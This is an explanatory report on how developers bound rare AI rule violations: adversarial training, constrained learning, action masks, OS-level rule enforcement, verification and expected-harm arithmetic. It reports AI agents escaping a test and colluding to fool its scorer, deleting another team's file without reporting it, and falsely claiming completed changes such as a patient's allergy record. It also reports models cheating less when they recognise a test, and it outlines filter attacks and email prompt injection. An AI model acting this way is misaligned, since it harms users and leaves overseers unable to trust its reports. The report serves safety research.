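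*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented attempt to reach very high reliability this way. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted a system that never produced one chosen kind of output, whatever the input. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The rule was that no one in the story could be injured in the new sentence. The researchers chose this rule arbitrarily, though partly because people could recognise violations fairly easily.

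Researchers left a story-writing model unchanged and added a filter, a smaller language model trained on 166,210 labelled examples. The filter estimated the chance that each proposed sentence contained an injury, and the system kept drawing sentences until one scored below a threshold of about 0.2%. At this threshold, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Human raters still liked the accepted sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many ways. A strict filter would reduce quality more in a task with few acceptable answers.

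The researchers then attacked the filter in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got a low score.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, reworded those passages.
3. Contractors edited injurious passages with a tool that suggested replacement words, starting with those that lowered the score most.

After each round, the researchers trained a new filter that included the new examples.

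The unfiltered model wrote an injury in about 2.4% of its sentences. The first filter reduced this to about 0.003%, before any adversarial training. The later filters did no better on ordinary inputs. In a test of 100,033 passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, each of the four filters missed two or three of the injurious passages. Two misses are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.0003% to 0.01%, so the test was too small to detect whether adversarial training had halved or doubled the rate.

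Adversarial training did make failures harder to find. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one.

| | First filter | Final filter |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

At that pace, a contractor with the tool would still find about 92 failures in a 40-hour week, down from 185. Ziegler and colleagues also found that most passages that got past the final filter had got past the earlier ones too, so three rounds of attacks had not removed these weaknesses, which had mostly been there from the start.

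In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The filter had also learned little from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted examples, most of which contained injuries.

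Redwood suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack, which would make that attack harder without making the filter more reliable elsewhere. The contractors had also written mostly borderline cases, and the researchers had updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. Redwood therefore did not rule out that adversarial training could work. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the team had hoped for "many nines of reliability", but that in hindsight the lack of improvement on ordinary inputs was not very surprising.

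Since then, the search for failures has become much more automated. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried without success to train a language model to attack their filter. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that can write attacks for goals it was not trained on, given only a description of the goal in words. Automated judges decided which attacks had worked, so some of the successes may be grading errors.

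Automated search still finds failures in models with extensive safety training. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model drew hundreds of confirmed harmful answers from each model tested within days, without a human expert. Developers can train models not to give these answers, but a later search that finds nothing may have missed failures that remain.

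Some failures would defeat any search of this kind. Filan quotes a hypothetical example from the Redwood paper, a model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. With 30 zero bits, about one input in a billion would trigger the failure, which is often enough to matter in wide use. The contractors' tool worked because small edits lowered the filter's score step by step. Here, a small edit to the input scrambles the whole hash, so successive edits can't move gradually closer to the trigger.

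### Training under a limit

Developers can also tell a system during training how many violations it may commit. The usual framework is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another to the rewards and costs described earlier, with a budget d that caps the average total cost. The system's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. If J_R(π) is the policy's expected total reward and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

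maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A common way to solve it is to put a price λ on each unit of cost and maximise the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

During training, the penalty weight λ rises whenever the cost exceeds the budget and falls whenever the cost is below it. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, a violation must earn at least λ in reward to be worthwhile.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how such a limit permits violations. A planner faces two equally common situations, A and B, and has three options in each. A risky plan earns a reward of 1.0 but breaks a rule 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8 and never breaks a rule in A, but breaks one 10% of the time in B. Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks a rule.

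| Limit on violations | Best choice in A | Best choice in B | Average reward | Violation rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5% for the plan chosen in each situation | Cautious | Stand down | 0.55 | 0% |

Under the average limit, the cautious plan is the best choice even in B, where it breaks the rule twice as often as the limit seems to allow. The Lagrangian gives the same result. Standing down in B becomes the better choice only if 0.3 > 0.8 − 0.1λ, which requires the multiplier λ to be above 5. But once λ passes 0.4, the planner chooses the cautious plan in both situations, the average violation rate reaches exactly 5%, and λ stops rising.

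If breaking the rule earns extra reward, the best policy under a limit d on violations will generally break it as often as the limit allows. Setting d to zero would formally forbid violations, but the penalty for each violation would then rise after every violation and never fall, which could push the system towards doing nothing. Like any penalty, it would also have no effect on a violation that never occurred in training.

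### What the limits achieved in simulated missions

Bagci and colleagues compared several kinds of limit in a commercial wargame simulator. Each learner chose among 8,640 plans for an air strike, including plans to stand down. Three constraints applied: at least 90% of the crewed aircraft had to survive, every surviving aircraft had to return with at least 15% of its fuel, and no crewed aircraft could enter closed airspace. With four or six aircraft per mission, losing even one violated the survival constraint.

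The researchers trained each learner three times, on 8,000 simulated missions each time. After each training run, they tested it on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios, for a total of 3,000 test missions per learner. Every constrained learner had a 5% limit, but what the limit applied to varied between learners.

The unconstrained learner broke a constraint in 1,325 of its 3,000 missions, or 44%. In 1,000 of these, an aircraft entered closed airspace, which the reward did not penalise. Routes through closed airspace earned slightly more reward than the open routes the learners found. In one scenario the difference was about 0.035, and the unconstrained learner took a closed route in every test mission. In the other 325 missions with violations, it lost aircraft, even though the reward included survival.

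The table shows violations by each learner's top-rated plan and by plans drawn at random from its policy. The worst rate is the highest violation rate for a top-rated plan in any one scenario and training run. The table omits one constrained method that learned almost nothing. A planner that always stood down would earn 0.340.

| Learner | Violations, top-rated plans | Violations, random plans | Worst rate | Average reward, top-rated plans |
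|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (PPO) | 1,325 | 1,286 | 100% | 0.686 |
| Average limit, by a price (PPO-Lag) | 12 | 174 | 5.0% | 0.581 |
| Same, with closed routes removed (PPO-Lag+M) | 203 | 237 | 76.5% | 0.570 |
| Average limit, checked at each update (CPO) | 50 | 153 | 17.0% | 0.497 |
| Average limit, by a simpler update (FOCOPS) | 12 | 87 | 4.5% | 0.500 |
| Screen on every plan (HardNet-PPO) | 16 | 19 | 2.5% | 0.574 |

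All the constrained learners in the table broke rules far less often than the unconstrained one, but an acceptable average sometimes hid a high violation rate in one scenario. In one training run, CPO's overall violation rate was 3.4%, within its budget, but all the violations occurred in a single scenario, where the rate was 17.0%.

PPO-Lag+M, which had the closed routes removed, never entered closed airspace in 6,000 test missions, while PPO-Lag did so in 76 of its 3,000 randomly drawn missions. PPO-Lag+M still had more violations in total, because it lost aircraft in one scenario. With only three training runs per learner, we can't tell whether removing the routes contributed to the losses or whether they were due to chance.

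HardNet-PPO, the researchers' own method, screened each plan separately. Five small networks each predicted the chance that a plan would break a rule, and the learner could choose the plan only if the highest prediction was below a threshold. The researchers adjusted that threshold using the last 2,000 training missions. HardNet-PPO was the only learner whose measured violation rate stayed at or below 5% in every scenario, for both top-rated and random plans. Because the screen relies on learned predictions, it does not prove that a plan will follow the rules, and it still permits plans with a small risk.

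HardNet-PPO's main drawback was inaction. In two scenarios it usually stood down, even though the unconstrained learner had sometimes found a plan that destroyed its targets without a violation in 200 test missions. To show with 95% confidence that a plan's violation rate is at most 5%, a learner needs 59 trials without a violation. HardNet-PPO reduced its exploration after each violation, so it often never completed those 59 trials. A perfect safety record can therefore mean either that no safe plan exists or that the learner stopped exploring.

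A limit of 5% is also far above the rates that concern most developers. A limit of one in a million would require about three million missions without a violation for each plan.

### Blocking actions that break a written rule

If software can check a rule before each action, it can enforce the rule without relying on the learned system to obey. An action mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the system chooses. Suppose an email assistant would file a message with probability 70%, ask its owner with probability 20% and delete the message with probability 10%. Masking deletion and rescaling the other two probabilities gives 78% for filing and 22% for asking. A shield instead lets the system choose, then replaces any forbidden choice with a permitted action, such as asking the owner.

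PPO-Lag+M used a mask to remove the closed routes. Unlike a penalty, a mask works even if a violation never occurred in training. But the software has to recognise the forbidden action, and an AI agent can often achieve the same result in several ways. If a mask blocks the assistant's delete button, the assistant may still be able to delete the message by writing and running a short program.

ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions inside the computer's operating system. Every program that the agent starts must go through the operating system to open a file, run another program or connect to a network, so ActPlane can catch an action inside a script even when a check on the agent's own tools would miss it.

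Somebody first has to turn each instruction into a rule that software can check. For the instruction "Run the tests before committing", one project's ActPlane rule blocks a commit, which saves code to the project's official history, unless a particular test command has succeeded since the code last changed. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 software projects and found 1,361 statements that required or restricted agent behavior. ActPlane can enforce about 45% of them. Most of the others concern what a file contains or how the agent reasons and writes, which ActPlane does not check.

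The researchers tested ActPlane on 38 rules. For each rule, an AI model created five recorded sessions, three of which broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. Another AI model had translated the rules for ActPlane without seeing these sessions. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three systems that checked only the agent's tool calls detected 34% to 40%.

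ActPlane missed the other 26 violations largely because the translated rules were too narrow. For example, a rule that names the usual program for committing code does not stop an agent that writes its own program to do so. Some rules were also too broad. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, in 17 of them because a rule matched actions it should have allowed. The researchers had designed these sessions to come close to a violation, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary work.

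An agent may also keep trying after it is blocked. The agent went on to comply after 31.4% of detected violations when ActPlane returned only a generic refusal, and after 97.7% when the message included the broken rule and what to do instead.

Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model the cases it had got wrong and let it rewrite each rule once, which raised the detection rate from 77.2% to 94.7%. But they measured the improvement on the same cases that had guided the revision, so the rules may do worse on new violations.

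In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, an agent without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. Some of the 28 it missed involved harmful messages or files, which it is not designed to assess. In others, the agent made its change inside a separate service, such as a database, that ActPlane did not monitor.

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in rules written by experts. The rules for a simulated household robot raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe sessions. A set of rules for agents that run code caught nearly every unsafe session but also flagged many safe ones.

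Ma and colleagues' method uses labelled sessions to find the conditions that best separate missed violations from false alarms, then edits the rules to include them. The revised robot rules missed 3 of the 52 unsafe sessions and raised 4 false alarms. Those 52 were all the unsafe sessions in the data, so they probably included cases that had guided the revision. When they learned the rules from 70% of the tasks and tested them on the rest, recall was 88.9%. That test had only about 30 tasks, so the true recall could be considerably lower or higher.

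Revising rules after each failure has the same weakness as adversarial training, because people can correct only the failures they have found. But a written rule is easier to inspect. A reviewer can notice that the email assistant's rule forbids deleting a contract but not overwriting it with a blank file, and fix the gap before anyone loses a contract.

### Proving that no input breaks the rule

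Formal verification uses software to try to prove that a system obeys a precisely stated rule for every input in a defined set. The set can be infinite, so a proof can cover more than testing, which checks one input at a time. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built an experimental version that replaced a large table of advice with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers as input: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

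Under one rule, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. The rule must hold for every combination of distances, angles and speeds within stated ranges. A tester could try a billion combinations and still miss a bad one between them, so a verifier calculates with whole ranges at once.

A toy network with one input x, which can be anything from 2 to 3, shows how this works. The network has two neurons:

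a = max(0, x − 1) and b = max(0, 4 − x).

The system's output is a + b − 2.5, and the rule is that the output must never be negative. Both a and b lie between 1 and 2, so the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Part of that range is negative, so these bounds don't settle whether the system can break the rule.

The verifier can then split the input range in half. For x from 2 to 2.5, a lies between 1 and 1.5 and b between 1.5 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 1. For x from 2.5 to 3, the ranges of a and b swap, and the output again lies between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every possible input, so the verifier has proved the rule. The first attempt was too crude because it used only the ranges of a and b and ignored that a rises exactly as b falls.

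Larger networks take far more work to verify. Each neuron of this type is either off, with an output of zero, or on, so the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers use ranges to rule out most combinations without checking each one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to prove that these networks follow several rules. Reluplex also found inputs that broke other rules, and it sometimes ran out of time without an answer.

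Verifiers have since advanced from networks with hundreds of neurons to image classifiers with millions of parameters. An annual competition compares the tools' speed and the size of problem they can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the latest round. A wider range of inputs also makes a proof harder. For large image networks, a typical rule is that no tiny change to one particular picture may change its label. Leading language models are thousands of times larger, and no published proof appears to show that one of them obeys a rule like "delete nothing without approval" on every possible input.

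Verification also requires a rule that a formula can express. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't use it for their story filter because no formula defines an injury in a story. Similarly, no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a stopped school bus. Engineers might prove that a robotaxi's planning software keeps the car still whenever the software detects a stopped bus, but this would not prove that the software detects every stopped bus.

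Even a correct proof can leave out something that matters. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, an ACAS Xu network can give advice that is right for the reported distance but wrong for the real one. A rule about each piece of advice also doesn't guarantee that a series of turns will keep two aircraft apart. If a proof assumes exact arithmetic, rounding by the computer might still cause a violation in a borderline case.

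Engineers can sometimes get a useful proof about a large system by proving something about a small part of it. For example, a short program could be the only part of an email assistant able to delete the owner's messages. Engineers could prove that this program never deletes a message without the owner's approval, and the proof would hold whatever the language model did. The owner could still approve a deletion by mistake. Likewise, a proof that a Waymo never passes a stopped school bus without a remote assistant's clearance would not have prevented the violation in Austin on 12 January, because the assistant gave the wrong answer.

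## When can a rare violation be tolerated?

A rare violation is tolerable when each one does little damage and people can correct its cause before the damage adds up. The expected harm is the violation rate multiplied by the number of actions and the average harm per violation, so a limit on harm sets a limit on the rate. A short test can confirm that a system meets the limit for mild violations. For severe ones, the test might have to be longer than the deployment, so developers need other grounds for confidence, such as independent safeguards. In late 2026, leading AI agents break rules in about 1% to 63% of runs on tests that give them an opportunity to do so.

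### When people can correct errors in time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of a system's decisions matters little. What matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Developers therefore don't have to anticipate every difficult case before release. The system may handle a new kind of case badly for a while, but retraining corrects this, and the bad decisions in the meantime do little harm.

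Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The system's total loss, compared with one that always pursues the right goal, should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

The loss per decision then shrinks as 1/√T, so a system that makes 100 times as many decisions loses a tenth as much on each. The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Theorists have proved such bounds for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects it to behave similarly.

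A misfiled newsletter fits this description. The owner loses a few seconds moving it back, and the developer trains on the correction. But somebody has to notice the mistake. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what the system is doing, a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps, even when no single step matters much.

The harm from a violation depends on the system's surroundings, so engineers can reduce it without changing the system. If an email service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, an owner who notices within that time that an assistant has deleted a message without approval can restore it with little trouble. This precaution does not help if the assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong person.

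### When one violation is too many

In 2016, Christiano had already considered the opposite case, an event that we would not accept even once. *Learning with catastrophes* (paulfchristiano, 2019) calls such an event a catastrophe and gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In his model, a system earns rewards over a series of episodes. During training, a judge can examine any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones, and decide whether it is catastrophic. In use, there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. He measures a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. No amount of reward can make up for a catastrophe, but somebody still has to decide how low the probability of one must be.

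With unlimited computing power, adversarial training would be enough to prevent catastrophes, because developers could search every possible environment before each episode and train the system until it caused no catastrophe in any of them. The search grows exponentially, so in practice developers can search only some of the environments, as Redwood Research did with its story filter.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether developers need to train specifically against catastrophes. He thought that if a system was corrigible, meaning roughly that it helps people to oversee and correct it, even modest ability would be enough for it to avoid them. Wei Dai replied that a system might only look corrigible in training and then pursue an unintended goal after release. On this view, developers need to train against catastrophes to get a corrigible system, and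 Shah agreed. The simulated mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese is a harmless example of the same problem, because its behaviour looked right in nearly all of its training mazes.

Shah also pointed out that the model assumes that some way of acting never leads to catastrophe, whatever happens. There may be no such way if the judge looks only at outcomes, because a pedestrian can step into the road too late for any car to stop. Christiano's definition does require a catastrophically bad decision, but Shah thought Christiano should have stated more clearly what the judge must be able to recognise. The distinction between decisions and outcomes affects which rules can be absolute. A car could in principle always stop for a school bus it can see, but no car can guarantee that it will never hit a child.

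### From a limit on harm to a limit on the rate

Most violations are neither trivial nor catastrophic. For these, let p be the violation rate, N the number of actions and s the average harm per violation. The expected harm is

H = p × N × s.

If the highest acceptable harm is L, the violation rate must satisfy

p ≤ L / (N × s).

Suppose a company's email assistants handle 100 million messages a year, and the company will accept an expected loss of $100,000 from each kind of violation. The table compares a misfiled newsletter, which wastes ten cents' worth of the owner's time, with the permanent loss of a signed contract, which costs $50,000.

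| | Misfiled newsletter | Deleted contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | $0.10 | $50,000 |
| Highest acceptable rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 million |
| Expected violations a year at that rate | 1 million | 2 |
| Trials without a violation to confirm it | 300 | 150 million |

The last row uses the rule of three. A tester could check 300 messages in a day, but 150 million messages is the company's entire traffic for a year and a half.

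This problem is general. Confirming the limit takes about 3/p trials, which equals 3 × N × s / L, so the test is at least as long as the deployment whenever a single violation would use up at least a third of the acceptable harm. This includes any rule for which one violation a year is already too many.

The other methods don't solve this problem. Replaying real conversations can't measure rates this low, importance sampling has been used to measure them only for simple events in small models, and a developer could not check an extrapolated forecast before release.

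The value of s depends mostly on the worst cases. In *Your AIs don't do what you want*, the site Reward Hacking in the Wild presents 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents as doing no real damage, 38.1% as recoverable, 17.1% as costly to recover from and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. If incidents at these four levels cost $0, $10, $1,000 and $100,000, the average is about $3,500 per incident, and the worst 3.4% account for 95% of the total. A developer who used the typical harm of $10 would set the limit on the violation rate about 350 times too high. Nobody has verified these reports, and people may be more likely to post about serious damage, so the real shares could be quite different.

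The developer also has to average over uncertainty about p. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its assistants delete contracts less than once in 50 million messages, but sees a 1% chance that a hidden fault has raised the rate to one in 10,000. The expected rate is then about one in a million, or 50 times the limit, and almost all of the expected harm comes from the possible fault.

### What the calculation leaves out

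Expected harm treats a million small losses and two large ones as equal if the totals match. That is reasonable for money that a company can repay. It works less well for a death or a leaked medical record, and it fails for harm that prevents later correction. Christiano's low-stakes condition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If nobody can estimate s, a developer can't use the formula to decide what rate is low enough.

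The average also doesn't show whether violations cluster. Suppose one assistant deletes an average of two contracts a year through independent mistakes. It will delete eight or more in a single year about once every 900 years. Another normally deletes none, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update goes to every copy and causes 200 deletions before anyone stops it. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but the second can lose $10 million at once.

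Copies of a system share its defects, so errors that would be low-stakes in one copy may not be in a large fleet. In Christiano's bound, k has to include the decisions of every copy. If 10,000 assistants each handle 100 messages a day, a fault that takes a day to fix affects a million decisions. Waymo's August 2025 release similarly reached most of its fleet within weeks. Shared software also makes it possible to update every copy quickly, which can't be done with human drivers. Waymo installed its November update on every affected car within two weeks.

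Agents can also influence one another. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. A risk calculation that treated these agents as independent would have been badly wrong.

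Some people deliberately look for rare violations. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes a record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes competitions in which participants try to make models misbehave. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. In the November 2026 competition, the most resistant model misbehaved in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times against that model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

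An attacker can reach an agent indirectly by hiding instructions in an email or document that it will read. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 such attacks succeeds. They range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Attackers also choose the targets where success is worth most to them, so they raise s as well as p. The violation rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to either value under attack.

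Finally, the formula adds up harm without accounting for who suffers it. The owner of an email assistant gets the benefit, bears much of the risk, and can decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. Children getting off a school bus didn't agree to share the road with robotaxis and gain little from them. When the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, Waymo alone decided whether to do so. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions. He also suggests a points system, like the one for human drivers, that would force a company to stop or restrict its service after repeated dangerous violations.

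### Is it enough to be safer than human drivers?

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that a good overall record excuses a specific failure. He argues that a human who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, whereas the states had taken no visible action against Waymo. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse, though Waymo says it was better.

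Koopman's estimate that Waymo's cars were ten times worse than human drivers is possible but unconfirmed. If they committed 24 of 3,000 violations in Austin, the estimate requires them to have been about one in 1,240 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. That is plausible for a small fleet in a large city, but the count needed to check it isn't public. The comparison with a licence is also a little unfair, because Waymo's software drives as far as thousands of people do, and thousands of careful drivers would commit some violations between them.

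His argument about past miles is more damaging to Waymo's case. If the violations began with new software in the autumn of 2025, the safe miles before that were driven by different software and did not show how the new version would behave around school buses. If they began earlier, Waymo either didn't know about them or hadn't fixed them. Either way, he asks what other hazards might appear as the company expands.

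The best reply to Koopman's article came from a reader, who commented that worse performance in a few rare situations may be worth accepting if self-driving cars are much safer overall and the result is many fewer deaths. Human drivers, who are the alternative, also break rules all the time by speeding or rolling through stop signs.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this reply is. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 109 deaths in ten billion miles. Suppose robotaxis would cause 80% fewer, or about 22, plus two more because of a school bus fault, which would still save about 85 lives. If they stopped for four hours on each of 180 school days, about 8% of the year, and human drivers covered those miles instead, the pause would prevent the two bus deaths but cause about seven others. On these figures, even the school district's modest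 request would lead to about five more deaths overall.

But Waymo could have dealt with the fault while keeping the cars on the road. Koopman notes that it could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either measure would still have saved most of the 85 lives in the example and might have saved the other two. Comparison with humans can justify using a system with a known defect, but not leaving the defect in place when a cheap precaution is available.

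The reply also depends on a reliable average. Waymo's published figures show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. That is good evidence about the software that drove those miles, but the next release could be better or worse. There is even less evidence about most AI agents, because nobody keeps national statistics on how often human assistants delete a contract or mislead a customer.

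### How aviation justifies one in a billion

Civil aviation sets stricter limits on more severe failures, much as the expected-harm calculation does. European certification guidance allows failures with major effects less than once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous failures less than once in 10 million, and catastrophic failures, which would usually destroy the aircraft, less than once in a billion.

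The last figure came from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally:

(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

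The number 100 was an admitted guess, but the resulting limit is still useful. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours. A particular failure whose probability is at the limit then has about a 9% chance of ever happening to that type of aircraft.

Manufacturers measure how often an airliner's parts fail and calculate how those failures could combine, instead of testing the whole aircraft for three billion hours. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers also look for events that could disable both channels, such as a fire or the loss of a shared power supply. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

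The guidance requires more rigorous design, review and testing for software whose failure would be worse. It doesn't require a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out like a mechanical part. Meeting these requirements doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and by Butler and Finelli's arithmetic no practical test could. Regulators accept the development process and the aircraft's structure as evidence in place of a measured rate.

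The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an argument can fail. A faulty reading from one sensor could make its flight-control software push the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly, but two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Waymo's system also relied on a human safeguard, the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer in January 2026.

Developers of AI agents could borrow the idea of independent layers. Suppose an email assistant attempts an unapproved deletion once in 10,000 messages, and a separate program fails to block one in 10,000 such attempts. If the failures are independent, a contract is lost at most once in 100 million messages, which meets the limit of one in 50 million. A tester needs about 30,000 trials to check each layer, compared with 300 million for the whole system. But independence is hard to guarantee, because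 an agent that keeps trying after a refusal may find a command that the program doesn't recognise.

### What developers accept in late 2026

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Each agent works through 25 scenarios, several times each. In one, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

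OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. These figures are uncertain, and the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each figure is also an equally weighted average across 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter a lot to someone whose work resembles that scenario.

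Opus 5.5 did much worse in a test of office work. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models access to a simulated company with ten business products, such as Slack and Salesforce. They ran each model three times on 41 tasks. Each task contained something that could lead an agent astray, such as a false message in the company's records or a confidential score next to the answer a customer wanted. A program between the agents and the company recorded and blocked every change they attempted.

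Agents committed a violation in 40% of the runs that ended with an answer (918 of 2,304). The four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had rates of 22% to 24%, and the worst, Kimi K3, reached 55%. The most common violation was a false claim, usually that the agent had made a change that the program had refused. These claims can cause harm even though they leave the records unchanged. In 10 of 57 runs of one task, the agent falsely told a clinic that it had corrected a patient's allergy record, and a doctor who relied on that could prescribe the wrong drug.

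A low violation rate did not mean that a model was useful. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the lowest violation rates, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. Violation rates also differed greatly between kinds of work, which the overall rates do not show. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but 12 in 36 runs that involved confidential fields or misleading documents. Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 12 violations in the 18 refund and order runs and 3 in the other 36. GPT-6 Astra's lack of violations on refunds and orders is weak evidence, because even 18 independent runs would only rule out a rate above 15%, and these were three repeats of six tasks.

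People reviewed every run that the grading software flagged, but the violation rates still depend on judgement. When Sadon and colleagues settled some unclear cases after seeing their first results, the rate for Opus 5.5 rose from 17% to 22%. They also left out runs without an answer, including all three runs of a task that Opus 5.5 refused to start. Counting those refusals as violations would raise its rate to 24%.

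Test results may also understate how often a model breaks rules if the model recognises the test. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was only one artificial task, but it suggests that a low rate on a recognisable test could understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

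Mild cheating may also be a warning of worse behaviour. The headline of Cawley's (2026) report on Gray Swan's results, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes this view. Faisal cites some evidence for it from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The harm a violation does can therefore be a poor guide to how seriously a developer should take it, though the research doesn't show that every model with an occasional lapse is dangerous.

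The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. In the expected-harm formula, if s increases tenfold, p must fall to a tenth of its value to keep the expected harm the same.

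Whether these violations are rare depends on the denominator. A rate of 22% is not rare among situations that tempt an agent to break a rule, but such situations may be uncommon in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 contains one, the rate falls to 0.022% of all requests, or about two violations a day for a company whose agents handle 10,000 requests daily. That rate would be one forty-fifth of the limit in the newsletter example, but 11,000 times the limit for the contracts.
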